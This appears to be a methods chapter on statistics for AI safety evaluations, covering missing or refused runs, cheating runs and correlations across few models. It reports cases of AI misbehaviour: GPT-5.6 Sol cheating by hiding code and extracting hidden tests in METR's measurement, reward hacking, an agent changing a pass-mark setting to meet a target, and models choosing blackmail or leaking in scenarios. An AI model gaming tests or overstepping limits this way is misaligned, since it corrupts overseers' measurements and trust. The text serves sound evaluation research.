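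In AGENTS4D, Zhou and colleagues separate safe runs in which the agent was confirmed to have encountered the malicious content from safe runs with no record that it did. They don't count the second group as evidence that the agent defended itself. They also judge completion separately from safety. In 4,344 of their 6,560 runs, the agent completed its task but also did something unsafe, so completion was not a sign of safe behaviour. Only 117 of the unsafe runs were incomplete (calculated).

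Completion rates can also change which of two models looks safer. In this made-up example, each model has 100 runs:

| | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the risky stage | 30 | 80 |
| Unsafe runs | 12 | 24 |
| Unsafe share of runs that reach it | 40% | 30% |
| Unsafe share of all runs | 12% | 24% |

The newer model behaves better when it reaches the risky stage, but it reaches it so much more often that it causes twice as much harm. The unsafe share of all runs is the share that reach the stage multiplied by the unsafe rate among those runs. For the earlier model, that is 30% of 40%, or 12%.

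The rate among all runs estimates how much harm to expect from each model in the same jobs, but the rate among runs that reach the risky stage is a better guide to how a model will behave as it becomes more capable. The earlier model's overall rate of 12% is reassuring only while the model remains bad at the task. If it reached the risky stage in every run and behaved as before, its overall rate would be 40%.

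Even the rate among runs that reach the risky stage depends partly on which scenarios each model gets through. The earlier model may reach that stage only in easy scenarios, while the newer one also reaches it in hard ones. If the hard scenarios are less tempting, the newer model will have a lower rate even if the two models behave identically in every scenario where both reach it. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the models scenario by scenario.

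### Gaps that differ between models

If every model lost the same runs, a comparison between them might still be fair. In practice, the gaps are often very uneven.

Bellibatlu and colleagues asked language models to judge which of two passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Of 1,000 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 an answer that the software couldn't read. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused.

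Evaluation software that treats refusals as unreadable answers would report that Sonnet failed to follow the required format 42% of the time. Sonnet actually failed to follow it in 22% of the requests it didn't refuse. Providers also label refusals differently, so software that recognises only one provider's label would report no refusals by the other providers' models.

The study mainly tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when the wording of the request changes. If the software counted refusals as verdicts, a judge that refused everything would appear perfectly consistent. Leaving refusals out can also bias the result, because a change of wording can itself cause a refusal. Bellibatlu and colleagues left them out but also calculated worst-case bounds. Sonnet's two verdicts agreed in between 48.6% and 74.6% of the 500 pairs, a wide range because the answer is unknown for 130 of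 them.

The same model can have few missing answers in one test and many in another. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about people described in short texts. One experiment varied the person's name and the other varied the dialect of the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to 69.6% of the questions in the first experiment and 100% in the second, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave usable answers to 99.8% in the first and 75.2% in the second.

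Törnberg attributes these gaps to refusals and safety filters on questions about negative attributes, and excluded the missing answers from the analysis. The overall completion rate in the first experiment was 97.8%, but some models have the most gaps on questions about negative attributes, which a study of stereotypes depends on heavily.

*Scoring missing answers as zero.* *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature. In the first run, 41 of 4,012 answers were blank, and 22 of those came from one model. In a second run with reworded questions, 860 of 36,227 answers were missing. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning accounted for 757 of these, more than a third of the answers it was meant to give.

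The treatment of those 757 answers decides whether the model ranks above or below its sibling, Ministral 3 14B Instruct:

| Missing answers | Reasoning | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as zero | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Dropped | 29.8% | 28.3% |

(The second row uses only the 199 questions to which Reasoning gave at least one readable answer.)

If every missing answer had earned full marks, Reasoning would have scored about 55% (calculated), so the bounds leave open which model ranks higher. In the first run, where Reasoning left no answers blank, human graders gave it 29.7% and Instruct 34.9%. This suggests that Reasoning may be the weaker model and that dropping its missing answers overstates its performance. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two runs used different graders and Reasoning ran at a different temperature in each.

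Turn limits affect agents just as unevenly. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks that used professional engineering software. Most tasks allowed 100 turns with a command line or 200 with a graphical interface. Of the 1,506 failures analysed, 706 ended at the turn limit. These included 24 of the 186 failures analysed for GPT-5.6 Sol and 137 of the 221 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

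Gao and colleagues give a zero to failed runs that ended at the turn limit or the five-hour time limit. If they had dropped these runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have risen from fifth place to first, with its score going from 26 to 56 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 52 (calculated). Dropping them would therefore reward a model for running out of turns or time on tasks it was failing. Zero is a fair score for what an agent can do within the limits, but it doesn't show what the agent could do with more turns.

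### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) ran into the problem in June, when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

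The estimated 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The rule is right for measuring how long a task the model will complete without cheating. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

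Counting cheating as success assumes the model could always have succeeded without cheating. Dropping the runs assumes they would have succeeded as often as honest runs on tasks of the same length. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work (calculated). The two larger estimates are extrapolations far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

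The true value may lie below the lowest figure or above the highest. Cheating that METR didn't detect counts as success under all three rules. The fitted curve can also move in the wrong direction when failures become successes, as it did in METR's earlier check on Claude Opus 4.6.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

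If the evaluator wants to know how often the model breaks rules, cheating is the result rather than missing data, and the evaluator should report its rate separately. METR notes that this rate can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. If the evaluator wants to know what the model can do honestly, the best remedy is to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

### What each remedy assumes

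The example with 50 runs shows how far the remedies can differ. Suppose 25 of the runs come from task A and 25 from task B. On task A, all the runs finish and 2 are unsafe. On task B, 10 runs time out and 6 of the other 15 are unsafe.

| Remedy | Unsafe rate (calculated) | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the timeouts | 20% | Timeouts would have been unsafe as often as finished runs overall |
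| Score them as failures to cause harm | 16% | No timeout would have been unsafe |
| Fill them in from the same task | 24% | Timeouts would have been unsafe as often as finished runs of the same task |
| Keep only tasks without gaps | 8% | The claim is about task A alone |
| Give worst-case bounds | 16% to 36% | Always, for these 50 runs |

Dropping the timeouts gives too little weight to task B, the more dangerous task, where all ten occurred. *Imputation* corrects this by filling in the missing results, assuming that 40% would have been unsafe, as in task B's finished runs. It works if results are missing at random within each task. The evaluator should fill the gaps many times with random draws and include the variation between these versions in the interval, because filling them once and treating all 50 results as real would overstate the evidence. A hierarchical model can make the same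 correction without a separate imputation step, but it also assumes that results are missing at random within each task.

Rerunning the timeouts until 50 runs have finished doesn't avoid the assumption either, because the replacements come only from runs that finish. Rerunning is reasonable when the evaluator's own equipment caused a fault such as a power cut. The evaluator should first check that the agent didn't cause it, since an agent that deletes the server's files may also crash the server.

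Scoring a missing run as a failure makes sense in a test of useful skills, because an agent that ran out of turns didn't do the job. In a test of dangerous skills, failure counts as evidence of safety, so under this rule every software crash makes the model look safer. Content filters can also cause missing answers, as they did for all 47 of Claude Fable 5's in LALA's second run. If a filter blocks a harmful answer in a safety test, the product is safe in that case with its filter on, but the result doesn't show how the model would behave without one.

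Comparing models only on the tasks they all completed ensures that they face the same tasks. Foster and colleagues tried this with the human scores from their first run, leaving 187 of 222 questions. No model's score moved by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight places stayed the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three answered, and the estimates of the effect of rewording barely changed.

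These checks are reassuring only about the questions that every model answered. A model's good answer is dropped whenever another model leaves the question blank, so adding one model that often refuses can change every other model's score. This remedy is particularly risky in a safety test, because the tasks that no model refuses are probably the mildest.

Worst-case bounds require no assumption about the missing runs, but they are useful only when few are missing. The bounds are two percentage points apart when 2% of runs are missing and about 33 points apart when a third are missing, which is usually too wide to support a conclusion.

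An evaluator who finds the bounds too wide can instead ask how different the missing runs would have to be from the finished ones to change the decision. Suppose the highest acceptable unsafe rate in the 50 runs is 25%. Eight finished runs were unsafe, so at least five of the ten timeouts would also have to be unsafe to exceed that limit. That is 50% of the timeouts, compared with 20% of all finished runs and 40% of finished runs of task B (calculated). The transcripts may show whether that is plausible.

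The evaluator should choose the rule for handling failed, excluded and missing runs before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to prefer the one that gives the expected answer. It also helps to publish, for each model and task, the number of runs started, the number lost to each cause, the number that reached the risky stage and the number that were unsafe. Readers who disagree with the rule can then apply their own.

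## How many models a correlation needs

A claim such as "more capable models misbehave more" compares models, so an evaluator who tests eight models 1,000 times each has a sample of eight. Treating the 8,000 runs as separate points would make a correlation of only 0.03 look significant (calculated). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) avoids this mistake when it tests whether a model's size affects how much training on insecure content makes the model misbehave. It collects 720 answers per model but reduces them to one figure per model before comparing that figure with model size.

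### Measuring and testing a correlation

A correlation describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Pearson's correlation* uses the values themselves:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Here x_i is the capability score of model i, y_i is its misbehaviour rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

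*Spearman's correlation* applies the same calculation to the models' ranks. It is 1 whenever the two rankings agree, even if the points lie on a curve. If no two models tie, it simplifies to

r_s = 1 − 6 Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. This made-up example has five models:

| Model | Capability score | Misbehaviour rate | Rank by capability | Rank by rate |
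|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 70 | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 80 | 40% | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.92 and Spearman's is 0.90 (calculated).

An *exact permutation test* shows how easily chance could produce such a result. If capability and misbehaviour were unrelated, all 120 ways of matching the five rates to the five models would be equally likely. Ten of them give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 in either direction: the order that matches the capability ranking exactly, the four that swap one pair of neighbours, and the reverses of those five. The p-value is 10/120, or 0.083.

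The usual test for Pearson's correlation gives a p-value of 0.025 on the same data (calculated). Part of the difference arises because the test assumes that both quantities follow bell curves, and five models are too few to check this.

### What a few models can show

With few models, only a very strong correlation is significant:

| Models | Smallest Pearson correlation significant at 5% (calculated) |
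|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.31 |

A Spearman test on four models can't reach significance at the 5% level, because there are only 24 possible orders and even a perfect correlation gives a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. With five models, a perfect correlation gives 2/120, or 0.017, but a single swap between neighbours raises the p-value above 0.05, as in the example.

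A study that can only just detect a correlation of 0.63 will miss a true correlation of 0.63 about half the time. For 80% power, the number of models needed is roughly

n = 3 + 7.85 / z², where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For a true correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549 and the study needs about 29 models. For a correlation of 0.7 it needs about 14, and for 0.3 about 85 (calculated). These numbers are underestimates, because the formula assumes that the models are unrelated to one another and that the evaluator knows each model's capability and misbehaviour rate exactly.

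A small study that finds a significant correlation usually overestimates it. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of six models has roughly a one in six chance of a significant result, and the measured correlation must be at least 0.81 to be significant (calculated).

Few studies state their power for correlations across models. Mahbub and Biswas (2026) do so in *STAMP*, for a method that predicts how well image classifiers will handle new kinds of images. They report power above 0.966 with 27 models and above 0.997 with 44, for true correlations of at least 0.7. They conclude that this rules out "under-powered false positives", but the 0.05 threshold sets the rate of false positives, whatever the power. Power is also lower for weaker correlations. With 44 models, it is only about 0.5 for a true correlation of 0.3 (calculated), and one of their results is a correlation of 0.31 with a p-value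 of 0.044.

### How noisy rates weaken a correlation

Extra runs of each model still help, because inaccurate rates hide a real correlation. Suppose the models misbehave in about 30% of runs on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The true rates then have a variance of 0.01, and K independent runs per model add noise with a variance of about 0.20/K. On average, the measured correlation is about

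true correlation × √(0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20/K))

For a true correlation of 0.7, this gives:

| Runs per model | Measured correlation (calculated) | Models needed for 80% power (calculated) | Total runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 46 | 460 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 16 | 3,200 |
| Unlimited | 0.70 | 14 | |

If models were plentiful, the most efficient design would be many models with a few runs each, for the same reason that new tasks are better than repeated runs when new tasks are freely available. An evaluator with only 12 models can't do this, so extra runs help a lot. Going from 10 runs per model to unlimited runs would raise the statistical power from about 25% to 74% (calculated).

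Repeating a few scenarios also leaves noise from the choice of scenarios. Some of that noise cancels, because a scenario that raises every model's rate by the same amount doesn't change the correlation.

Noise in the capability score weakens the correlation in the same way. An evaluator can estimate the true correlation by dividing the measured one by the square-root term, but this widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so it can't make a non-significant result significant.

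### A pattern that four more repeats removed

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had six models act as clinical agents on 16 invented patient cases. They measured how often each model changed its answer on six decisions, including whether to admit the patient and whether to prescribe an opioid, when nothing about the case had changed. To find out whether different models were unstable on the same decisions, they took each of the 15 pairs of models and correlated the two models' rates across the six decisions. The data points in each correlation are therefore decisions rather than models, but having only six of them imposes the same limits.

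With six repeats of each case, three stable models seemed to resemble one another, and so did two unstable ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues then ran four more repeats on five of the six models. The pattern disappeared, so they withdrew the finding.

For the two unstable models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 mini, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.83 and the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.058. With six points and no ties, the possible values of Spearman's correlation are about 0.06 apart, so the smallest possible fall was enough to cross the significance threshold (calculated).

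After ten repeats, only one of the 15 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet, had a p-value below 0.05. Their correlation was 0.94, with a p-value of 0.017, which was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Under the strict Bonferroni correction, the threshold for 15 tests is 0.0033. The smallest p-value possible with six points is 2/720, or 0.0028, so only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would have passed (calculated). The two Claude models were also the only pair from the same developer, but Bellibatlu and colleagues rightly say that one pair can't show that the developer is the reason for the correlation.

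In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, the share of repeated decisions that differed ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Of the two smallest models of known size, with 4 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, one had the lowest share and the other the highest. The researchers describe this as an observation about these six models, not a test of whether size matters.

### Unequal runs, ties, outliers and missing models

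A model that misbehaves in 0 of 3 runs gets the same rank as one that misbehaves in 0 of 300, even though the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 63% for the first model and 1% for the second.

Giving more weight to models with more runs helps, but weighting in proportion to the number of runs gives them far too much. If nine models have 10 runs each and a tenth model has 300, the sample is worth only about 1.7 equally weighted models (calculated). A better weight for each model is one divided by the sum of the true variance between models and the noise variance of that model's rate. With the variances from the earlier example, the ten models are then worth about 8.3 equally weighted models (calculated).

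A hierarchical model also accounts for the number of runs. If rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 20 points, it might estimate 18% for the model with 0 of 3 and 0.4% for the model with 0 of 300 (calculated). It can also directly estimate the correlation between the true rates and capability, with an interval that allows for the noise.

Ties at zero are common in safety tests because many models never show the behaviour. Suppose only one model out of eight misbehaves, and it is the most capable. Spearman's correlation is 0.58, but the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, because any of the eight models could have been the one to misbehave by chance, and the correlation would be equally strong if it were the least capable (calculated). A harder test can break the ties, but extra runs of the same easy test may not.

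*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) had this problem with a jailbreak test, which uses specially worded prompts to get a model to answer harmful requests. With one wording, 11 of 22 models refused everything. Averaging over three wordings left no model with a perfect score. The correlation with AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, rose from 0.50 to 0.72 after adjustment for general capability.

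A single extreme model can create a correlation. If nine models show no correlation and a tenth is four standard deviations above their average in both capability and misbehaviour, Pearson's correlation across all ten is 0.64, just enough to be significant with ten models. Spearman's is only 0.27, because it counts the extreme model as one rank above the next (calculated). A *leave-one-out check*, which repeats the calculation without each model in turn, would reveal the problem, since the correlation is zero without the extreme model.

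The last difficulty is that one missing score can decide whether a correlation is significant. Suppose nine of ten models rank in the same order on capability and misbehaviour, and the tenth, the most capable, has no misbehaviour rate. Leaving it out gives a perfect correlation. If its rate were the lowest of the ten, the correlation across all ten would be 0.45, with a p-value of about 0.19 (calculated).

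Zeng, Adams and Bodenham (2025), in *Exact Bounds of Spearman's footrule in the Presence of Missing Data*, work out such bounds in general, using *Spearman's footrule*, which adds up the absolute differences between the two ranks instead of their squares. They find its lowest and highest possible values, whatever the missing data might have been, and call a correlation significant only if every possible p-value is small enough. In their simulations, the test has good power mostly when fewer than 15% of the pairs are incomplete. It also assumes no ties, so it doesn't suit an evaluation in which many models score zero.

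Two models in the AgentHarm comparison had no usable score. Without them, the correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 from resampling developers. When Wang and colleagues tried a fine grid of possible scores for both models, the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. But if both models were very safe, the 95% interval widened to −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero.

The four methods solve different problems:

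| Method | What it deals with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by precision | Different numbers of runs | Needs an estimate of how much the true rates differ |
| Hierarchical model | Different numbers of runs, noise and related models | Depends on the prior when there are few models |
| Leave-one-out check | One model or developer that drives the result | Gives no confidence interval |
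| Bounds for missing ranks | Models with a missing score | Too wide if many scores are missing |

With a dozen models and a similar number of runs for each, a plain Spearman correlation with a leave-one-out range and bounds for any missing models is probably enough. A hierarchical model is more worthwhile when the number of runs varies a lot between models or there are enough developers to estimate how much they differ.

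### Models that are related

Models from one developer share training data, methods and safety policies, so they are not independent data points. Suppose 20 models come from five developers, four from each, and half the variation in both capability and misbehaviour is between developers. The 20 models then give about as much information about a correlation as 11 independent models, so the correlation must reach 0.60 rather than 0.44 to be significant (calculated). An ordinary permutation test doesn't correct for this, because it shuffles related models as if they were unrelated.

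The dependence is even stronger when the data points are pairs of models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied whether models that write differently also make different mistakes, which matters when one model checks another's work. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers together, since similar texts compress better as a pair. They compared this difference with how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests.

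Tieman and Markou's 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them. If one model has an unusual style and makes unusual mistakes, all 37 of its pairs will support the trend. So they resampled models rather than pairs. They drew 38 models at random with replacement, formed every pair except those that matched a model with itself, and recalculated the correlation. They did this 2,000 times for each test.

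After controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, the correlation averaged −0.216 across the ten tests, so pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer mistakes. It was negative on all ten tests, but the interval from resampling models excluded zero on only four. If the 703 pairs had been independent, any correlation stronger than about 0.07 would have been significant (calculated).

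Tieman and Markou also report a 95% interval of −0.309 to −0.122 for the average. They calculate it using the ten tests as the sample, although all ten use the same 38 models. The interval is therefore good evidence that the trend would appear on other tests of these models, but weaker evidence that it would appear with other models.

Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) fits a hierarchical model that estimates one correlation between language families and another within them. For one pair of grammatical features, it finds a clear correlation between families but inconclusive evidence of one within them. The same method would suit AI models grouped by developer. A correlation between developers could arise if those with the most capable models happened to have lax safety training, so a correlation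 within developers would be better evidence that capability itself plays a part.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest correlations in a safety study. The researchers sent 669 requests for harmful images, such as forged records and dangerous medical advice, to 11 image generators. Three AI judges scored how closely each image followed the request, how fully it showed the intended harm and how usable it would be for that harm. Generators that followed requests more closely tended to produce images that showed the harm more fully (Spearman correlation 0.96) and were more usable for it (0.95).

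The correlation counts each generator equally, however many valid images it produced, and leaves out refusals. Equal weights are reasonable here because even the generator that refused most often refused only 5.4% of requests. Leaving out refusals matters slightly more. If every refusal had received the lowest harm score, the correlation would have been about 0.90 (calculated) instead of 0.96.

The 11 generators come from only five developers, but this doesn't explain the result either. When each developer is left out in turn, the correlation for the harm shown stays between 0.93 and 0.98. With one average per developer, the two rankings for the harm shown agree perfectly (p = 0.017). For usability, two neighbouring developers swap places (p = 0.083). All these figures are calculated from the published averages.

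Zhu and colleagues' measure of capability is weak. They use the score for following the request, but all the requests were harmful, so an image that follows one closely will almost inevitably show the harm. Their result therefore shows little more than that poor image generators are also poor at making harmful images, not that better generators are more willing to make them. In fact, the generators that followed requests more closely also tended to refuse more often, with a correlation of 0.61 (calculated). A fairer test would measure capability on harmless requests.

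### Do more capable models misbehave more?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models misbehave more or less. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents for *reward hacking*, passing the tests an agent can see without doing the job they are meant to check. It finds less reward hacking in models that score higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test it uses as a rough measure of capability. In *EvilGenie* (2025), reward hacking also generally falls as models solve more problems. But on ambiguous problems, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate, while Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. With only nine ambiguous problems and one run of each, a rate near 30% would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points (calculated).

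*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models of different sizes within a family. In one scenario, an agent had to grade students by a fixed policy while under pressure to reach an 85% pass rate. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss ran the grading program, got 71% and stopped. The larger one read the program, found the setting for the pass mark and changed it until every student passed. Greater ability can thus make misconduct possible. In other cases it helped a model recognise an ethical limit, and the paper concludes that scale has no fixed effect on safety.

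The study by Wang and colleagues provides a more direct test, because they later added models to their own sample. They started with 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with MMLU and a set of hard science questions. For misbehaviour, they recorded how often each model chose blackmail or leaking in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and misbehaviour was 0.44. (The paper scores safety rather than misbehaviour and so reports −0.44.)

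Taken alone, the correlation of 0.44 is just significant, with a rough 95% interval from about zero to 0.74. A study of 21 models has about a 50% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size, and 80% power would take about 39 models (calculated). Run-to-run noise was not the main problem, because the models' rates of misbehavior spanned at least 1% to 85%, and 100 decisions are enough to separate models that far apart. The two models at those rates didn't fit the trend. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the best science score among the 18 models with results on the three main safety tests, misbehaved in 1% of decisions, while the much weaker Mistral-Large misbehaved in 85%.

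Wang and colleagues then tested 19 more models, in two batches. The correlation was −0.07 for these models and 0.16 for all 40. Before the second batch, they had predicted correctly that the combined correlation would be close to zero, but wrongly that its interval would exclude the original 0.44. The difference between the correlations for the original 21 models and the new 19 is not significant (p ≈ 0.12, calculated). So the data don't show whether the original correlation was due to chance or newer models really differ from older ones.

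Six developers had at least four models each in the larger sample. The correlation between capability and misbehaviour was positive for some of these developers and negative for others, with an average of 0.14. Models with similar capability scores often behaved differently if they came from different developers. This evidence doesn't support a general claim that more capable models misbehave more, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

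Small samples can produce misleading correlations, as two other results from the study show. With seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless actions as harmless seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. That is close to the 27% expected by chance for two unrelated rankings of seven models (calculated).

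The correlation of −0.64 was never significant, so a permutation test would have prevented that mistake. It would not have prevented the other one, because the correlation of 0.85 between MMLU and the score for recognising harmless actions had a p-value below 0.01 (calculated) among the first nine models. With 20 models, that correlation was 0.16. A significance test can't correct for an unrepresentative set of models, or for a researcher who looks at many correlations and notices the largest.

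### When the models are the whole population

Some researchers reply that frontier models are so few that a study may include all of them. They argue that such a study has no sampling error, and that it makes no sense to ask for 29 models when only a dozen exist.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, make this argument about safety benchmarks, describing their 31 as a census of all that qualified over about two years, not a sample. Yet they calculate p-values and power. They find, for example, that researchers who publish benchmarks respond faster to questions about their code than other safety researchers do (p = 0.044). When they left out each benchmark in turn, this difference remained significant in only 16 of 31 cases. A difference within a whole population needs no p-value, so testing it makes sense only if the finding is meant to hold for other benchmarks,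 such as future ones, which would make the 31 a sample.

The same distinction applies to models. "Among the 12 frontier models available in September, the more capable ones misbehaved more often in this test" describes only those 12 models, so testing all 12 is enough to support it. A regulator or customer choosing among them may need nothing more. If a study covers most of the population, the sampling error is smaller than usual. With 16 of 20 models, for example, the standard error is about 45% of its usual size (calculated).

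Even when an evaluation includes every model, each model's measured rate is still noisy. If the true correlation among those 12 models were 0.7, the correlation measured with ten runs per model would be about 0.40 on average, and could easily be zero.

The reply also doesn't help with claims about models that don't exist yet, which are usually the claims that matter for safety. Anyone who claims that misbehaviour will increase as models become more capable is treating the current models as a sample from a process that will produce more. The 19 models that Wang and colleagues added show how quickly new ones can change the result. The claim that capability causes misbehaviour is even harder to support, because newer models also differ from older ones in their safety training, and we can't separate the two effects even with a complete list of models.

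An evaluator with only four or five models can instead ask the narrower question of whether one model misbehaves more than its predecessor. The sample for that comparison consists of tasks and runs, and the evaluator can add more of both. Several such comparisons, each between versions of one developer's model, would be better evidence of the effect of capability than a correlation over the same few models, provided that the developer did not also change the safety training between versions.
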